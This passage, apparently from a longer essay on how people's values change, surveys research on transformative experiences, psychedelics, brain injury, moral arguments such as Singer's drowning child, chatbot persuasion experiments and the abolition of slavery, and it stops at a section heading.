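Critics have mostly attacked the step from 3 to 4. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that one can estimate how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like, by asking people who have had it. Paul answers that people who rely on others' reports give up choosing from their own point of view. These reports are also hard to rely on because the experience may change the values people use to judge it, as with the vampires, who all recommend becoming a vampire but judge by the values they have as vampires.

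Richard Pettigrew says that someone who doesn't know what an outcome is worth to them can weight several possible utilities by probability, much like the diner in the last section who was unsure whether the suffering of fish mattered. This deals with step 4. For step 5, he proposes giving some weight to the values of one's earlier and later selves, but how much weight remains a hard question. Agnes Callard objects to picturing value change as a single leap. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work gradually toward a value they only dimly grasp, such as a student who takes a music class to learn to love music.

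Paul suggests that people may choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. I find the reply from testimony to step 4 convincing, since people sensibly avoid many pains they have never felt. But it doesn't refute step 5, because reliably predicting your future values doesn't by itself give you a reason to want them.

The argument also doesn't show that the new values are wiser than the old ones. If a hospital had sent a father home with the wrong baby, he would probably have come to love that one instead, and he doesn't love the neighbours' baby as his own. Attachment explains this partiality in a way that insight into the worth of babies would not, even if he says that he now sees how much a child matters.

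### Sudden transformations, near-death experiences and psychedelics

The most dramatic reports come from *Quantum Change* (2001), a study of sudden personal transformations by the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca. They recruited 55 people, largely through a newspaper story, and asked them to rank their values before their transformation and now. The men put wealth, adventure and achievement at the top of their old lists, and spirituality, personal peace and family at the top of their new ones. The women's top values moved from family and independence to growth, self-esteem and spirituality. Some people described a sudden insight, others a mystical experience that seemed to come from outside them.

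Nobody had measured these people's values beforehand. They listed their earlier values from memory, often years later, and had volunteered because they believed they had been transformed. A man who now values peace may remember his younger self as greedier than he was. The interviews are good evidence that such experiences happen and matter to people, but they can't show how common they are or how much anyone's values changed.

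Research on near-death experiences has a similar weakness. Pim van Lommel and colleagues (2001) interviewed 344 Dutch patients soon after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and 62 reported such an experience. At later interviews, those patients described less fear of death and more belief in an afterlife than the other survivors did. Identifying the two groups early was an improvement, but the patients still judged their own change by looking back. Less fear of death also follows naturally from belief in an afterlife. If that explains the change, the patients revised a factual belief, whether true or false, and still wanted to go on living.

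Researchers can measure people before and after they take a psychedelic drug. Katherine MacLean and colleagues (2011) gave psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, to 52 volunteers. The 30 who had a full mystical experience scored higher afterwards on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, and were still above their starting level more than a year later. In a study of treatment-resistant depression, Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris (2018) found that seven patients felt closer to nature and held less authoritarian views after taking psilocybin, unlike seven healthy people of similar age who did not take it. These samples are small, and people usually know when they have taken psilocybin and may expect it to change them.

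A drug may lead someone to notice a reason to change their values, though the drug itself is only a cause and not a reason. Suppose a woman on psilocybin realises that she has neglected her brother for years and that this bothers her. She can check the next day whether she has neglected him, and she might have reached the same conclusion on a long walk. If instead she becomes convinced only that everything is sacred, and her only support for this is the strength of the feeling, it's harder to rule out that the drug simply produced the conviction.

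### Brain injury and medication

Brain damage can change a person's values without any reasoning. The usual example is Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod going through his skull in 1848. His doctor reported that he became rude and unreliable, and that his friends thought him "no longer Gage". But the records are sparse, and Gage later worked for years as a stagecoach driver in Chile, so the change may have been less complete or less permanent than the legend suggests.

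Frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain, gives better evidence. The neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) examined 72 patients and found seven whose sense of self had changed dramatically, with new political, social or religious values or a new style of dress. In six of the seven, the damage was greatest in the non-dominant frontal lobe, usually the right. Such patients may defend their new opinions, but their reasons don't explain why their opinions changed when they developed the disease.

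Some drugs for Parkinson's disease imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, and a minority of patients who take them develop an urge to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. In a study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found disorders of this kind in 17 per cent of those taking such a drug and 7 per cent of the others. A man who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it has probably acquired a craving and kept his values, but that description fits less well a patient who enjoys gambling and sees nothing wrong with it. The urge often fades after doctors reduce or stop the drug, even though nobody has given the patient an argument against gambling or new information about it.

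## Can an argument alone change what a person values?

A drug or a brain injury can change people's values without giving them any reason to change. An argument can change them only by giving reasons, so if moral insight ever changes anyone's values, this should be clearest in people whose values changed because of an argument. Philosophers who hope to change lives often use *consistency arguments*, in which they try to show people that their own commitments rule out something they do or approve of.

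### The drowning child

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees from East Bengal destitute. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of sending it to famine relief. He took it for granted that it is bad when people suffer or die because they have no food, housing or doctor, and wrote that those who disagreed "need read no further".

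He then imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, since muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's death. A general principle would explain this judgement: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it. But the principle makes no exception for distance, or for cases in which millions of other people could help too. It therefore also covers someone who buys new clothes to look well dressed and could have given the money to the refugees. (Singer prefers a stronger principle, on which people must give until they would sacrifice something *comparably* important. That could mean giving until another pound would hurt them as much as it helped a refugee.)

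The argument shows that a reader can't hold all three of these claims:

1. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
2. Giving the price of a new coat to famine relief would prevent something very bad, at no morally significant cost.
3. There is nothing wrong with buying the coat.

Singer gives up the third claim, but logic only requires giving up one of the claims, not that one in particular. A reader who thinks that aid rarely reaches the hungry can deny the second. A reader can also reject the first and still rescue the child, because the judgement about the pond also follows from narrower principles, such as a duty to rescue people in front of us. A utilitarianism website's *Study Guide* to the essay discusses objections under the headings of salience, repeatability and emergencies, and each suggests a way to narrow the principle.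 For example, a pond rescue is usually over in a minute, whereas someone who gives the price of a coat to famine relief today can be asked for the same amount tomorrow. It would even be consistent, though monstrous, to give up the judgement about the pond and let the child drown.

Singer recognises that someone could reject the principle, but says that otherwise the conclusion must stand "however strange it appears", and that how people ordinarily judge has nothing to do with its validity. He is right about validity, but a strange conclusion can still be a good reason to doubt a premise.

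### Which claim gives way

The argument leaves open which claim a reader should doubt. If three claims cannot all be true, a consistent person's probabilities for them can add up to at most 2. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.95 for each claim, which makes a total of 2.85. To be consistent, she has to lower the total by at least 0.85. She could cut her confidence in the third claim to 0.1 and start giving, or cut her confidence in the principle to 0.1 and buy the coat.

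Her choice will depend partly on how firmly she held each claim before and on whether she thinks of a narrower principle. How much she would have to give up to follow a principle has no bearing on whether it is true, but it may well affect how hard she looks for an exception. The people around her also influence her choice. Singer observes that in a society where a rich man who gives 5 per cent of his income counts as very generous, a proposal to give half will seem absurdly unrealistic.

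So the same valid argument can make one reader generous and lead another to adopt more selfish principles. To explain why someone accepted a conclusion that demands sacrifice, we have to know what they already cared about.

### People who followed an argument a long way

Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor, gave nearly all of his fortune of about 45 million dollars to charity, mostly for health. In 2003 he gave a kidney to a stranger, against his wife's wishes. Ian Parker profiled him in *The Gift* (*The New Yorker*, 2004). Kravinsky had read that a donor's risk of dying from the operation was about 1 in 4,000. He reasoned that refusing would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. The calculation assumes that the stranger would die without his kidney and that the two lives belong on the same scale. Someone who thinks it reasonable to care far more about their own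 life can accept the arithmetic and keep both kidneys. Kravinsky seems to have cared about strangers long before he made this calculation, since he had taught troubled children in Philadelphia before he became rich.

Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning* (2015) portrays several people who make extreme sacrifices for others. One is Julia Wise, a social worker from the Boston area who, with her husband, gave away a large part of their income. She did not need a philosopher to persuade her that other people's needs mattered as much as her own, because she had thought so since she was a girl. By the same reasoning, she decided not to have children, because the money it takes to raise a child could save the lives of several others. But the argument did not remove her wish to be a parent. She later wrote in her essay *Cheerfully* that she had always wanted children and that the decision made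 her bitter and miserable. She and her husband then changed their minds and had children, although the argument against it was as good as before.

The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that nobody should have children. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. This would explain why most people think it wrong to create a child who will be miserable, but see no duty to create one who will be happy. It also implies that not creating a person spares them every pain and deprives them of nothing. Most readers decide that something must be wrong with the premise. Benatar accepts the conclusion, but he has reportedly held antinatalist views since childhood, so he probably held the view before he had this argument to defend it.

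Careful reasoning can also lead to conclusions that most people find abhorrent. Michael Tooley's *Abortion and Infanticide*, published in the same year as Singer's essay, argues that a being has a right to life only if it has a concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences. Tooley concluded that abortion does not violate a fetus's rights, because a fetus has no such concept. A newborn has none either, so he also concluded that killing one soon after birth need not be wrong. When Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva defended a similar view in 2012, they received death threats. Many opponents of abortion agree with Tooley that birth makes no difference to a being's right to life. Since they are certain that killing a newborn is wrong, they conclude that abortion is wrong too.

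In each case, the argument extended or defended a concern the person seems to have had already. But these four people were chosen because they are remarkable, and all of them were unusually willing to act on their conclusions, so their lives can't show how arguments affect everyone else.

### Ethics professors and their students

If arguments often changed people's values, one might expect professional ethicists to behave differently from their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a series of studies, summarised in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023). Ethicists were no better than other professors at giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers or returning library books. In a 2014 survey, 60 per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals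 as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not reliably different from the 45 per cent of professors outside philosophy who had.

These comparisons can't rule out that arguments once changed the ethicists. The ethicists may have changed only as students, or they may behave as their colleagues do. To measure an argument's effect, researchers need to give it to some people and not to others.

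Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, ran an experiment with 1,143 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. About half read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering that factory farms cause. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch a short film with footage from factory farms. The other students read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity. Schwitzgebel expected no effect on what the students ate, while his two co-authors expected the first group to buy less meat. The university's meal-card records covered 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that read Rachels and stayed at 52 per cent in the other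 group.

The fall came from many students eating a little less meat, and it lasted at least several weeks. Almost none became vegetarian. In a questionnaire about a week after the discussions, 43 per cent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others. But the correlation between a student's opinion and the share of their purchases that contained meat was only −0.13. The students also received ten-dollar vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in both groups only 10 per cent of those who used one chose a meal without meat or fish.

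The film and the teachers might have had more influence than the argument, since all the teachers in the meat sections were vegetarians. The 2023 study therefore used teachers with varied diets and showed the film in only about half of the classes. It had purchase records for 113 of these students and for 226 others who had not taken the classes. The two studies found the following shares of all purchases, including snacks and drinks, that contained meat:

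| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: studied charity | 28% | 29% |
| 2020: studied meat | 28% | 25% |
| 2023: not in the classes | 31% | 30% |
| 2023: studied meat, with film | 30% | 21% |
| 2023: studied meat, without film | 30% | 25% |

Students of non-vegetarian teachers cut back about as much as students of vegetarian teachers, so the teacher's example can't explain the result. Among students who had not seen the film, the fall was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant for purchases of at least $4.99. Their opinions still shifted as much as those of students who had seen it. Overall, agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. Reading and discussion were evidently enough to change students' stated opinions, and the film may have done more to change their purchases.

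Other students also mattered. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5 per cent in one class to 79 per cent in another, and one teacher reported that after a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, others seemed to follow.

Even the part of the effect that came from the argument may not involve a new final value. Rachels relies on the premise that causing great suffering for a small pleasure is wrong, which most students presumably accepted before they read him. They may have eaten less meat because they had learned more about farms, as the diner had learned about pain in fish, or because the class made them think about something they usually ignored. Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect from a different kind of information when they taught economics students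 how meat affects the climate and health. The share of the students' meals with meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year.

Singer's article on charity seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that students who had read it were *less* inclined to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than those who had studied the ethics of eating meat. They may have resented the challenge, or understood for the first time how much Singer was asking. Either way, a consistency argument allows this response, because a person can resolve the inconsistency by giving up the principle instead of the luxuries.

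### Arguments and donations

Singer's argument was more effective when people were asked to give less. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, entered American adults in a draw for $100 and asked how much of it they would give to a charity working on global poverty if they won. Some first read a version of the pond argument with an added claim that evolution explains why people favour nearby victims. Others saw an appeal with a picture of a single child in need, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. The analysis covered 975 people.

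The control group promised $35.66 on average, those who read the argument $41.83, and those who saw the child $45.51. Combining the two appeals did not reliably raise more than either alone. The effect of the argument is a little uncertain, since its reported 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero.

The researchers also asked people how much moral responsibility they had to help children in severe poverty. Those who had read the argument scored 3.34 on average and the control group 3.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Singer concludes that people have such a responsibility, so if the argument had persuaded its readers, their scores should have been clearly higher. It more likely reminded them of a concern they already had, when they could act on it with money they had not yet received.

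Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath (2025), in *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, also found that a Singer-style argument raised donations, though a recipient's testimony raised them more. So did a report on the results of a cash-transfer programme. The researchers then gave one group figures that made the programme look highly effective and another group figures that made it look barely useful, and both groups donated about the same amount. People seem to have responded to the evidence without noticing what it implied, so they were probably not reasoning their way to a new value.

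### Rokeach's self-confrontation experiment

Milton Rokeach used his value survey to confront people with an inconsistency in their own answers. In the late 1960s, students at Michigan State University ranked the 18 values on the survey's first list. He then told some of them that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that those students cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights ranked equality higher than opponents did, and invited them to compare their own rankings. The control group only ranked the values.

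The students Rokeach had confronted moved equality up their lists, and still ranked it higher 15 to 17 months later. A few months after the session, all the students received a letter from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, inviting them to join for a dollar. More than twice as many confronted students as controls responded favourably. The letter had no obvious connection with the experiment, so a wish to please Rokeach can't easily explain the difference.

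Logically, a student could have removed the inconsistency by caring less about freedom. But Rokeach had made it fairly clear which correction he favoured, and he had also told the students what their peers thought, so social influence probably played a part. Rokeach himself thought that people change when they become dissatisfied with themselves, and students who said they were dissatisfied with their rankings tended to change more. His explanation depends on prior standards, because only someone who already wants to be fair-minded will mind learning that they care mainly about their own freedom.

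### Arguments with and without stories

Attitudes to unpopular groups are harder to shift, since people may have to admit that they have been unfair. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, ran three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 American voters. In the first, canvassers went door to door to talk about unauthorised immigrants. Some used arguments alone. Others used the same arguments but also told personal stories, asked voters for theirs, and listened without criticising.

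Arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or on support for policies. The conversations that included stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for at least four months. A shift of this size would move a voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Two other experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, produced effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

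The result counts against the idea that a good argument is enough on its own, at least in door-to-door canvassing. But the stories may also have given voters reasons. A voter who hears how a family lives in fear of deportation learns something about what a policy does to people, and may already believe that families should not have to live like that. A later paper, *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023), supports "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of members of the other group. This fits the possibility that the stories inform people as well as move them.

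### Chatbots as moral persuaders

Chatbots let researchers test arguments in long conversations at low cost. Many of the best-known experiments tried to correct factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, but several recent ones targeted moral attitudes. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, had 1,108 American adults talk with a chatbot either about immigration, in the style of the canvassers, or about smartphones. Prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations lower in the immigration group immediately after the conversation. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) tested arguments about free trade and about legal markets in kidneys. Its chatbot appealed to consequences, moral rules or emotions, or told a story. All four approaches shifted attitudes at first, and most of the changes remained a week later.

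Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, went beyond opinions on single policies. They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from total well-being, and 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one or the other. To measure the effect, the researchers separated two inclinations that a single answer mixes together. In some dilemmas a harmful act does more good than harm, and in others it does not. The standard calculation is:

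*U* = (share of harmful acts rejected when they do *not* pay off) − (share rejected when they do)

*D* = (share rejected when they do pay off) ÷ (1 − *U*)

*U* measures sensitivity to outcomes, and *D* measures unwillingness to do harm regardless of the outcome. Someone who rejects 90 per cent of the harmful acts that do not improve the overall outcome and 60 per cent of those that do has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86.

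Each chatbot raised the inclination it had argued for and left the other about where it was. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in *D* and 0.98 in *U*. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. These effects are far larger than the canvassers', but the test was also much easier. People gave their second answers right after discussing each dilemma, and the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their answers.

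In a second experiment, 274 people gave their views on subjects the chatbots had not discussed. People whose aversion to harm had risen were less willing to vote for any of 11 proposed policies, from compulsory organ donation to legal abortion, while the rise in sensitivity to outcomes had no reliable effect on their views of any policy.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that a chatbot can push the same people's moral judgements in opposite directions. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 to 9. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Among the 26 people for whom the study could compare both directions, the low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from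 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes remained two weeks later. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle as the explanation. People's views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently, which suggests that the conversations had not altered their wider moral outlook.

A chatbot's influence depends partly on what people think it is doing. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but it persuaded people less when they were told it was trying to persuade them. This could be sensible, since a campaigner is likely to leave out the best points on the other side. It also means that people had partly been trusting the speaker, not just weighing the argument.

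### Does any of this require moral insight?

The chatbot experiments make moral insight a less likely explanation of changes like these. If people had changed because they saw a moral truth, they should have moved towards it whichever chatbot they talked to. Instead, they moved towards whatever view the researchers had chosen. Most people already care about both rules and outcomes, so a chatbot only has to make one of them more prominent. This also answers a possible defence of moral insight, that each chatbot made people aware of a real consideration because rules and outcomes both matter.

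Outside the laboratory, arguments usually produced modest changes, such as people eating somewhat less meat at lunch. The size of these effects doesn't settle whether argument alone can change values, because an insight could be rare or could fade. Rokeach's students kept their new rankings for more than a year, but most of the other experiments followed people for weeks or months at most. None of the experiments shows a person giving up one final value and adopting another that nothing in their earlier outlook supported.

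A direct test would give an argument to people who do not care at all whether strangers or animals suffer, and see whether they begin to care. Singer excused such readers at the outset, and the experiments did not separate them from everyone else, so neither provides this test.

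## Did moral argument end the slave trade, slavery and duelling?

Experiments on argument usually follow people for a few weeks and ask little of them. The campaign against slavery lasted for generations and threatened large fortunes, so it is a harder test of what moral argument can do. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, points out in The New York Review of Books that people around the world accepted slavery for millennia with hardly any protest. Aristotle and Aquinas thought it a necessary part of an imperfect world, and John Locke, the philosopher of liberty, defended it in the Americas. Yet Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in its colonies in 1833.

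A new law doesn't prove that anyone's values changed, since power can pass to people who wanted the law all along. The Quakers are better evidence, because many of them gave up their own slaves.

### How the Quakers gave up slaveholding

The Quakers are a Protestant group that began in England in the mid-17th century. Their American members owned and traded slaves from the beginning. In 1688, four settlers at Germantown, near Philadelphia, wrote a protest in which they asked fellow Quakers whether they would like to be treated as slaves. Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, calls it the world's first unreserved denunciation of slavery, but adds that the settlers also feared that competing with slave labour would lower their wages. The Quaker meetings that received the protest took no action.

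Benjamin Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, tried harder to get attention in the 1730s, but most people thought he was a crank. He once burst into a Quaker meeting dressed as a soldier and stabbed a Bible in which he had hidden a bladder of red juice, to show that owning slaves amounted to murder.

The historian Christopher Brown told 80,000 Hours that Quaker critics argued slavery conflicted with commitments Quakers already held. Slavery required violence, and Quakers were pacifists. It made owners rich, though Quakers professed to live simply, and it gave owners a power over other people that conflicted with humility. These were arguments from consistency, so only Quakers had to answer them. Quakers had no clergy with the authority to silence dissenters, so the critics could keep making these arguments for decades.

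War on the Pennsylvania frontier gave the arguments more force. In 1756 the Quakers gave up control of the colony's government, and many began to ask whether they had grown too worldly. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* reports that when the region's Quakers met two years later, some wanted to soften the existing advice against buying slaves, and others wanted to wait until God opened a way to free them. John Woolman had just travelled through the South, where he had given money to slaves who served him in Quaker homes. He told the meeting that this was "not a time for delay" and that God might answer the slaves' cries with terrible things. The meeting urged members to free their slaves and appointed a committee, with Woolman on it, to visit every family.

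Woolman's committee had thousands of families to visit and could only try to persuade them. In 1776 the Yearly Meeting told local meetings to expel members who would not free their slaves. According to Friends Journal, the Yearly Meeting had no slaveholders left by about 1778. A Quaker who freed his slaves in 1758 had probably changed his mind, but one who waited until 1776 may only have wanted to keep his place among the people he worshipped and did business with.

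The same arguments persuaded far fewer Quakers where slavery mattered more. In Barbados, whose sugar economy depended on slaves, Quakers quickly silenced the few dissenters. Pennsylvania and its neighbours depended less on slaves, who were usually between 5 and 10 per cent of the population and did the same kinds of work as poor white people. London Quakers readily agreed that Friends should not own slaves, since hardly anybody in England did, but at first they refused to ask Parliament to end the slave trade. Critics could argue from principles that other Quakers shared, but whether those Quakers listened depended a good deal on how much they stood to lose by agreeing.

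Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolteacher, took the case against slavery to people who were not Quakers. For about twenty years, most antislavery writers modelled their work on his pamphlets and books.

### Clarkson's prize essay

One of Benezet's books reached Thomas Clarkson, a Cambridge graduate in his mid-twenties. In 1785 the university's vice-chancellor set a Latin essay competition on whether it is right to enslave people against their will. Clarkson had won a prize the year before and felt he had to protect his reputation. He wrote in *The History of the Rise, Progress and Accomplishment of the Abolition* (1808) that he was "wholly ignorant of this subject" and had only a few weeks. He read the papers of a dead friend who had been in the trade, questioned officers who had served in the West Indies, and hurried to London for Benezet's book after seeing it advertised in a newspaper.

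The book led Clarkson to reports by men who had lived in Africa, some of whom had traded in slaves. He thought these men reliable because they had no wish to incriminate themselves and had written before anyone proposed abolition. He had expected to enjoy inventing arguments, but the facts kept him awake, and he left a candle burning so he could write down ideas in the night.

His essay won. On the ride home after reading it aloud in Cambridge, he kept getting off his horse to walk, and tried to persuade himself that what he had written could not be true. Near Wades Mill in Hertfordshire he sat down by the road, and it occurred to him that if the essay was true, "it was time some person should see these calamities to their end".

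The doubts he describes were about the facts. He never records wondering whether it might be acceptable to kidnap people and chain them in a ship's hold if the reports were accurate. If the reports had turned out to be false, his distress would presumably have gone. So although he looks like a man converted by his own argument, he had learned something about the world and applied values he already had.

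His sense of what he personally had to do changed more, though slowly. He envied people with money and seats in Parliament, worried that he was too young, and settled at first for translating the essay into English. Then a Quaker friend of his family met him by chance in the street and introduced him to a Quaker bookseller. Through the bookseller he met William Dillwyn, a former pupil of Benezet, and was astonished to learn that other people were already working on the cause. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, thinks that Clarkson also saw the movement as a way to make his name. Clarkson told the Quakers that he had entered the competition for honour but had since come to act from duty. He published this account more than twenty years later, after the campaign had won, and he may have remembered his motives as simpler than they were.

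### The British campaign

In 1787 Clarkson and a mostly Quaker group formed a committee in London to abolish the slave trade. William Wilberforce, an evangelical MP, led the cause in Parliament. Campaigners distributed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, organised petitions, and asked families to stop buying sugar grown by slaves. In 1792 the House of Commons voted for abolition by 230 to 85, but the House of Lords blocked it. The French Revolution and the slave uprising in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, then frightened many supporters away, and Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807.

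Most abolitionists expected slavery itself to wither once the supply of captives stopped. When it didn't, they campaigned for gradual and later immediate emancipation. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to free some 800,000 people in the colonies. The act compensated their owners and required most of the freed people to work several more years as unpaid "apprentices".

About 1.5 million people signed antislavery petitions at the height of the campaign. Ryrie dates these signatures to 1787–91, and Davis dates them to the last months before emancipation. The later date is more likely, since *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate that a fifth of British men over 15 signed in 1833.

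The number of signatures doesn't show that a million people had changed their values. A weaver in Nottingham had no slaves to lose, and may never have thought about slavery before someone handed him the petition. Brown told 80,000 Hours that opposing slavery required almost no sacrifice from most Britons and let them feel virtuous.

Education also explains less of abolition than Aaronson supposed. In *William Wilberforce and the Ambiguities of Christian Antislavery*, Coffey quotes the historian Roy Porter, an admirer of the secular Enlightenment, who concluded that evangelicals and Quakers, not the liberal intelligentsia, had led the campaigns. Coffey thinks this needs qualifying, because liberal politicians such as Charles James Fox were vital to the campaigns' success.

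### Had slavery stopped paying?

For over a century, most British historians described abolition as a victory of conscience over self-interest. Eric Williams rejected this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain gave up slavery when it was no longer useful. In his account, American independence had sent Britain's Caribbean colonies into permanent decline. Only protective duties kept them going, and these led to overproduction and made sugar expensive in Britain. Meanwhile, British industry was turning to free trade and no longer needed the slave colonies.

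From the 1970s, Roger Anstey, Seymour Drescher and David Eltis showed that the decline had not happened. The British slave system was still expanding at the start of the 19th century, and slave labour in the Americas reached its greatest economic importance after Britain left the trade. Drescher called his book *Econocide* because he thought abolition was comparable to suicide for an important part of Britain's economy. Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

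Williams was still right to look for a connection with industry. Figueroa and Fouka collected about 12,000 petitions sent between 1788 and 1833 and found that parishes petitioned more as they industrialised. Campaigners might have been drawn to towns that were already growing for other reasons, so the researchers used coal deposits and 15th-century water mills to predict where industry would develop, and found the same pattern. On a surviving 1806 petition from Manchester, manufacturers were the largest group among signatories with known occupations, and they tended to sign earlier than others.

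Figueroa and Fouka also looked at the members of Parliament who debated emancipation in 1833. Of those with merchant interests, 30 per cent had links to slave ownership, compared with 15 per cent of the gentry and 7 per cent of titled nobles. Only one manufacturer had such a link, and manufacturers were more likely than others to vote against the slaveholders. But income can't be the whole explanation, because the nobles had fewer links to slavery than the merchants and were no friendlier to abolition. Manufacturers also talked more about harm and fairness than other members did, even in debates on other subjects. The researchers found no sign that manufacturers voted for emancipation because they wanted free trade.

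If this is right, industry gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and whose values already favoured it. The law could then change without many people changing their minds, much as public opinion can shift through cohort replacement.

### From disapproval to action

Brown begins his own explanation by pointing out that disapproval of slavery had achieved little. Roman lawyers had called slavery contrary to nature, and European philosophers had discussed natural rights for centuries, yet nobody had built a movement on either idea. He compares this with his own diet. He thinks the amount of meat he eats is ethically indefensible but eats it anyway, like many of the ethics professors in Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey.

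Brown argues that the American Revolution made the difference. Colonists who objected to British taxes appealed to their natural rights, and British writers replied that slaveholders had no right to talk about liberty. The Americans answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side intended to free anyone, but the quarrel led people to see slavery as something people were to blame for, rather than a fact of life, and it made opposition to slavery a mark of good character. Brown calls this advantage "moral capital", and groups with different aims wanted it. Evangelicals, for example, hoped it would make piety respectable.

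Losing the war also made some Britons wonder what they had done to deserve it. In 1783, the year Britain conceded defeat, a court heard an insurance claim over the slave ship *Zong*, whose crew had deliberately drowned 131 captives. Ryrie thinks many Protestants saw the slave trade as a national sin that God was already punishing. The Dutch case supports the idea that circumstances mattered more than doctrine. Dutch Protestants read the same Bible, including the Golden Rule, but had almost no abolitionist movement, and the Netherlands kept slavery until 1863.

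The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further and doubts that moral principles could have settled the dispute. Slaveholders accepted the Golden Rule and disagreed only about how to apply it. An owner could reply that if he were as unfit for freedom as he believed his slaves to be, he would want a kind master. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that even opponents of slavery reasoned with a bias towards people like themselves. The French philosopher Condorcet, for example, demanded equal rights for women at once, but his plan for emancipation would have kept many people enslaved for decades so that their owners would not be ruined.

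Anderson thinks that powerful people notice such biases only when others refuse to cooperate. Slaves ran away, broke tools and published accounts of what they had suffered. Their continued escapes to the northern United States were also evidence against a common defence of slavery, that slaves lived better than wage workers there. No stream of free workers went south to become slaves.

Events in the British colonies only partly support Anderson's view. In 1831–32 Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, led about 60,000 slaves in Jamaica in a largely peaceful strike, which planters and soldiers put down brutally. The revolt helped bring about emancipation, but according to Ryrie, attacks on white missionaries outraged the British public most. After an earlier rising in Demerara, the death of one missionary in prison had caused much more outrage in Britain than the killing of 250 slaves.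 Resistance moved the British public partly through sympathy for people like themselves, which is the bias Anderson hoped resistance would correct.

Anderson's other remedy is to try out new arrangements and see whether everyone affected can live with them. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after slavery. Freed people contested the terms and won more freedom than they would have had under many white abolitionists' principles. They also partly corrected white people's racist beliefs about them.

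These trials had mixed results, though. Abolitionists had predicted that free labour might be more productive, and planters that little work would get done. Brown thinks the planters were largely right. Someone who cared only about sugar production would have counted this against emancipation, while the freed people cared more about choosing their own work and keeping their wages. A trial can show people what a new arrangement is like, but they still need a standard for judging it.

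### Consistency in the other direction

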